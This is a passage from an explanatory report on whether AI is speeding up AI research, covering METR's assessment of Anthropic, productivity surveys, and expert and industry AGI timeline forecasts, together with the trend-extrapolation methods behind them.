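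Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga (2026) reported. Brinsa writes that the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

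Measurement is likely to get harder. Once models pass nearly every task in a benchmark, better models can't score much higher, and Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching that point. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

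### Could something else explain it?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for the apparent speed-up in AI progress that doesn't depend on AI doing the research. In 2024 OpenAI introduced models trained on a large scale to reason before they answer, and its scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. AI agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused this. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, and it may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year or so later, in which case each company has sped up once and the industry as a whole has not sped up a second time.

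This matches METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but differs on what has kept the pace up since. METR thinks AI has become the main cause, but a lasting change of pace doesn't prove that, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. Anthropic probably redacted the evidence that might decide between the two explanations.

Another possibility is that the doubling is partly a one-time gain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

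### How much faster would researchers have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

She starts by assuming that AI caused the whole doubling. METR's guess is slightly lower. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought the pace to 1.8.

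She then splits progress into two sources, more computing power for training and better algorithms that get more out of it. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. If each source used to supply half of the progress, and computing power still contributes the same amount, algorithms have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

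Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and that extra labour can partly make up for missing experiments, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. If computing power is instead two-thirds of the research input, as the post on the Effective Altruism Forum treats it, the pace grows with the cube root of labour, and the same speed-up would take 8 to 27 times as much.

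The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the necessary uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up people's work) is about 10, though she calls this very uncertain.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This is different from giving each researcher nine more colleagues, who would get in one another's way. She warns that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

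Conversely, anyone who finds a tenfold uplift implausible has reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling, or that progress has doubled at all. Cotra is somewhat reassured by informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own uplift at about 12.

### Do the companies contradict one another?

Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 suggests that AI-written code does not necessarily speed up AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

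Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses it similarly. Chan and Huamani report that in September he had already called recursive self-improvement the primary driver of AI's advances.

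The two statements from Google DeepMind mostly address different questions, since the October report concerned the pace of progress and Kavukcuoglu its causes. As ideas get harder to find, even steady progress takes more and more research effort, and AI may now supply some of the extra effort that once came from hiring. AI could therefore be a major factor in progress even if progress isn't accelerating. Releases could also come faster without progress accelerating, if each one brings a smaller improvement. The statements still conflict somewhat over the recent gains. In October the company attributed them to computing power and organisation, in a report that at least had an index behind it, while in November Kavukcuoglu attributed them partly to AI.

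In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims seem to conflict, but the explanation may be that a company can use a modest amount of computing power to train each model and far more to run the experiments that show how to train it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X at about the same time that people tend to overestimate how much computing power goes into training each model. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

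Kaplan's account supports METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it lowers Cotra's estimate. If algorithms used to supply four-fifths of progress, they need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. On Cotra's other assumptions, that takes about 5 times the labour at the start. But people were improving algorithms long before AI could help them, so Kaplan's account doesn't show how much of the recent improvement came from AI.

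He also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text after the first stage of training. It doesn't reflect gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist thinks caused the acceleration. But 机器之心 noticed that an unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. The newest gains therefore probably don't come from reinforcement learning alone.

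### Feeling faster and being faster

The figure of 12 that Cotra mentions comes from Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. In March 2026 the median answer in a staff survey had been 4, which already seemed too high to some outsiders. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that such a gain would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all AI help but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had also considered an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options.

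People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised controlled trial in which 16 open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to what AI does for programmers, because the models are much better now and people have more practice with them. METR ran another trial covering late 2025, but such trials have become hard to carry out. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, writes that AI now helps enough that developers' preference for using it ruled out a randomised trial, so there is no equally clean measurement for current models. The gap of 40 percentage points between what developers felt and what METR measured is still a good reason to be wary of polls.

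Asking about value as well as speed can at least make surveys more informative. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased each in their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without the project gaining much from it. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

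Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code engineers produce. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest model, their output is then multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. It falls to about 2 if AI uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, which the 2025 trial suggests is possible. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, and he noted that others at METR disagreed.

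That is a quarter of Cotra's figure, but Kwa made his estimate some months earlier and counted only help with coding. He also thought that about 3.5 times the labour would double the pace of research. His calculation gives labour slightly more weight than experiments, and it does not account for the share of progress that comes from training compute or for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up.

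## What dates have experts given, and how have earlier predictions fared?

Most forecasts of human-level AI are moving earlier, as one would expect if AI has begun to speed up its own development. In 2026 several heads of AI companies gave dates between 2027 and 2030, while the typical member of a large expert panel said about 2050. The most famous predictions of the 1960s were far too early, but since about 2022 forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too late.

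### Predictions that have come due

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In his paper of the same year, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Neither prediction came true by its deadline.

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right, though their open-ended prediction was much easier to get right than Simon's.

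Vinge's window, from 2005 to 2030, has about four years left. Kurzweil has kept to his long-standing predictions that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity will follow in 2045. The 2029 date used to look wildly optimistic, but some company leaders now give earlier dates.

The best-known study of such predictions is *How We're Predicting AI*, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published in 2012. They collected 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to amateurs', and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. A date 15 to 25 years away is close enough to be interesting but far enough off that few people will remember to check it. If people in every decade predict human-level AI in about 20 years, they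 are probably not relying on much evidence.

### Asking researchers

A survey is less affected by any one forecaster's quirks. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups, including people who had attended conferences on AGI and the hundred most cited researchers in AI. About 31% replied, 170 people in all. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. People from the AGI conferences gave the earliest dates, which isn't surprising, since people who think AGI is far off are less likely to attend.

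Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues then began a series of larger surveys. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. As *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's wording, because it covers every task and because the machines have to be cheaper. Other participants got a question about the automation of all occupations. Grace's team repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023:

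| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The team got these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. A median from an averaged curve hides a lot of disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 participants' combined forecast also gave a 10% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2027.

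The low response rates could bias the forecasts toward earlier dates if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to answer. Grace's team found that most of the groups they could compare replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the opinions of people who didn't answer are unknown.

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task hardly moved in the first six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate team's 2019 survey of researchers, which gave 2060. Among participants who had also answered in 2016, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant. The date for every task then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. The question's wording stayed the same, but ChatGPT came out in between.

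### Every task by 2047, but every job by 2116

The two right-hand columns of the table can't both be right. A job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

The survey's wording rules out an obvious explanation, that laws, customs and customers' preferences will keep people in work after machines could replace them. AI Impacts told participants to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

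Each participant was asked only one of the two questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Their answers probably differed because the questions brought different things to mind. People asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just imagined a robot performing surgery, they may have felt that automating all occupations was very far off. "Every task" is more abstract, and it is easy to give an earlier date for it without thinking of surgeons.

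A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. Half of the participants gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success, while the other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 or 40 years. The two forms ask for the same information, but people given fixed years tend to give answers that imply later dates.

Most researchers seem to work out a date only when someone asks for one, and their answer depends on how the question leads them to think. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that even experts on AI systems have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can tell whose judgement to trust.

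AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the experts' answers on tasks and occupations and recommends quoting a range instead of a single year. The pooled answers give full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a fairer summary than either 2047 or 2116, though it is less useful for planning.

The change between surveys may be more informative than the dates themselves, since the wording stayed the same. But the date for all occupations moved later by almost thirty years between 2016 and 2022, while AI improved a great deal, and then earlier by 48 years in a single year. Opinions about AI may have changed that much, or forecasts of events a century away may be mostly noise.

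### The panels and forecasting sites of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also puts the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

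In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Since a median date means a 50% chance by then, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (50% of 80%). By the same rough calculation, the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. The dates are also for when most of the panel would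 *agree* that AGI exists, which may be some time after it arrives.

The panel's median estimate of 2050 and the 2023 survey's estimate of 2047 were each 24 years away when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala found many failures among predictions made about that far ahead. The two estimates may still be right, but this record is a reason not to assume they are more reliable than company leaders' dates.

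The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would compare with electricity, 24% that it would compare with agriculture and 11% that it would compare with the rise of humans. The last figure is probably the closest the panel came to giving odds on the singularity.

Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' probability estimates, gives much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice charity, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was about 50 years away. Nearly 2,000 people have contributed, and such combined forecasts have done well on near-term political and economic events. It is unclear whether this carries over to AGI, since forecasts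 for the 2030s can't be scored for years.

Metaculus uses a different definition too. A single system has to pass a long Turing test against determined questioners, do well in a broad exam, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. A system with no robot to control could count as AGI for LEAP but not for Metaculus. But Metaculus doesn't require the system to be good at the practical work of accountancy or law, let alone better than nine out of ten professionals. Much of the gap between 2033 and 2050 may come from the difference in definitions, and some of it from who chooses to answer.

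Drawing a trend through forecasts from different groups is risky. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that expert medians have fallen from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. But the 2060 date comes from surveys of machine-learning researchers, and the 2033 date comes from Metaculus users, who answered a different question. Both groups' dates did move earlier, but the researchers' dates moved less than that comparison suggests.

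All of these figures predate METR's November report on Anthropic, after which several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's forecasters now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher, a narrower milestone than AGI, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) round-up *Quickly, There's No Time*, which also covers many sceptics.

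### What the heads of AI companies say

Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. His earlier estimate was three to five years, according to Hunt's *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala explains in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Altman thought AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 as his date in interviews in 2025, according to a table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

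In September Musk predicted that AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). He sets a higher standard than Hassabis but gives an earlier date, so their disagreement isn't just about definitions. Musk has also repeatedly changed his dates, having earlier predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and then AGI by the end of 2026.

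Altman said in July that we were in the singularity, but on a podcast released on 6 December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he uses the word loosely.

The heads of AI companies see models months before outsiders do, and they know how much computing power their companies will have next year and which experiments have worked. This should help them predict the next year or two. It helps less with obstacles that nobody has reached yet, and on those they may know little more than a well-informed professor.

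They also have an interest in predicting that AGI is near, because a company that seems close to it can raise more money and attract better staff. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspects that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". Selection also skews their forecasts towards early dates, even if they are honest, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to start a company to build it.

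But marketing doesn't explain everything they say. In the December podcast, Altman also argued for limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go, which he said he found hard to accept. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research if necessary. It gives no date, but it states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Most of the signatories probably believe what they signed, because although warning people about a product can advertise its power, giving governments the means to slow AI research could hurt the signatories' own industry.

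AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three were predictions for 2025: Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The fourth was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

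Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are probably bolder than average. Grading them as hits or misses also treats a prediction that comes true a year late like one that never comes true. Amodei, for example, missed his deadline, but AI now writes much of the code at leading companies. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, takes lateness into account and finds the leaders only a little too optimistic over the previous eighteen months. Anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

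That correction can't simply be applied to AGI, because it comes from predictions about the next step in a process already under way. AGI forecasters also have to allow for problems nobody has met yet. If the correction did carry over, Hassabis's two to three years could become as many as nine.

### Too early before, too late since

Forecasters outside the companies have recently made the opposite error, underestimating how fast AI would progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about the risks of the coming century, along with shorter-term predictions that could be used to check their accuracy. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, but it did so in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

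A single surprise proves little, because things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but there have been many surprises, and most have gone in the same direction. Some researchers even underestimated what AI could already do. In the summer of 2022, participants in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to be able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes by 2025. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compared the survey's milestones with events, judged that AI had already done so in 2021.

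The largest errors have been in forecasts about mathematics. When AI Impacts again surveyed more than a thousand researchers in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. LEAP's experts expected faster progress. In 2025 they gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such rapid progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

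Todd scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for hype. Yet he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

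He gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast or fall back, so he often picked a number halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed fast. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of problems it can solve, and the next step of the same size takes it to 8%, not 6%. Scores therefore rise slowly at first and then quickly, so people who extend the early scores in a straight line predict too little progress.

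One forecast in LEAP's spring survey was nearly reached before the survey closed. The institute asked experts to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

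Forecasts of AI companies' sales were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Although AI's abilities and sales have exceeded the forecasts, forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined answer in a survey of forecasts for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The participants expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030, far earlier than LEAP's experts expect AGI. Their accuracy on benchmarks could suggest that people who give early dates understand AI better and that their dates deserve more trust.

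Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups forecast 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks high scores mean AI is close to doing people's work. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, whose work on economic growth also appears in the debate over an intelligence explosion. Lifland's median forecast for AGI at the time was around 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly that it will take several decades.

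## How do forecasters work out a date from trends?

Most forecasters who show their working use the same method. They pick a quantity that has been changing steadily, estimate what value it would have when AI reached some milestone, and extend the trend until it reaches that value. Kurzweil used the price of computing power. More recent forecasts use the length of the tasks AI can complete, or how much AI speeds up programmers. Extending the trend is easy, but forecasters disagree about its starting value, whether its rate will change, and what value the milestone requires.

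### Computing power

Kurzweil estimated how many calculations a human brain performs each second, then extended the trend in falling computing prices to find the year when a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power. He arrived at 2045 by following the same trend to the year when the machines built that year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined.

Hardware as powerful as a brain still needs the right software, so in 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Nobody knew the figure, so she used a range of estimates based on biology, which she called biological anchors. The lowest was about 10^24 operations, roughly what one brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest was about 10^41, her estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She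 gave most weight to figures in between, for training neural networks of about the brain's size. She then projected trends in algorithms, chip prices and budgets to estimate when somebody could afford each amount. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

Her lowest and highest anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart. Even if better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets gave developers ten times as much effective computing power every year, the two anchors would lead to dates 17 years apart. Little that AI systems did in the meantime could show which anchor was right.

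### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, starts from what AI systems can already do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has a collection of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it has an AI model attempt each task six times. Models fail more often at tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the results that can be written like this:

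p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

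From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. After METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the recent pace looked faster, and forecasters now usually assume a doubling time of about four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that revision, puts the new growth rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

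The faster pace quickly made one of Cotra's forecasts look too low. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next version of Claude, released two and a half months after the five-hour model.

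Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The horizon was estimated at 12 hours in February 2026, so it would have to double 3.8 times. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 167 hours in May 2027. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in the spring of 2028. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so uncertainty about the starting point alone can move the date by more than a year.

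The intervals are so wide because METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it has only an estimate of how long a person would need. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced much longer tasks and some that require judgement.

### Does the line bend?

A straight line on METR's graph rests on the assumption that each doubling is as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this by reanalysing the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast growth on the graph may partly reflect a range in which longer tasks are barely harder.

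Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for changes of pace in four measures of capability, including METR's. Progress had sped up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models, and for those three, two separate straight lines predicted the data best. That supports forecasting from the newer, steeper line, but not assuming that the line will keep getting steeper.

Critics have argued that an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, fits the data about as well as an exponential. METR answers that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that if you fit an S-curve to its early part alone, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that the trend will never level off.

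The trend could also speed up. People can work through projects of almost any length, so AGI would arguably have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. The doublings would have to get quicker at some point, but how much quicker is a guess. According to a January 2026 note by METR (2026) on the measure's limits, changing that one number in the AI Futures Project's model can move the date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

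The horizon that AI must reach is just as uncertain. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs. A new model had impressed him, and he cut the estimate from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group has since conceded that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon.

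The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks. One 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A company also can't hand over critical work to an AI that fails half the time. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more, but to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in every band of task lengths, which is more than its whole original collection.

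### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project therefore looked for a quantity with a clearer finishing line. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, settled on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

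months to go = D × log₂[(threshold − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

D is the doubling time in months, and the threshold is the uplift at which a company would have an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, or from August 2026 to May 2028.

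Anthropic's own staff reported faster progress, with an average uplift of 4 in a spring 2026 survey. The group calculated from successive surveys that the excess was doubling about every 3.5 months. At that rate, growing from 3 to 19 takes 2.7 doublings, or a little over nine months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2027, a year earlier.

The table also includes a case with a threshold of 32, the median in the group's full model, and one with an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest believable figure. The 1.04 comes from the bottom of the range in a METR trial, which METR thinks understated the benefit because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

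| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Threshold | Time needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | spring 2030 |

Uncertainty about the threshold now matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by only four months. The bigger problem is the starting point, because the method requires an estimate of how much AI helps today, and most of the evidence on that comes from asking people.

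The raw surveys imply a doubling time shorter than 3.5 months. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group used a longer doubling time because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. But some of the apparent growth could come from surveying different people and averaging their answers differently. The 1.25 is a median among people chosen from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey.

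Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this needn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing. They are right if people overstate the *excess* by a constant factor. If everyone reports twice the true excess, a rise from 0.25 to 3 is really a rise from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still twelvefold. But the exaggeration could well grow, because staff who have just been given a much better model, at a company where everyone is talking about acceleration, may exaggerate more than they did the year before. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because two researchers he respects, one of them Lifland, thought the doubling time was longer than the surveys suggest.

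### Three methods, one answer

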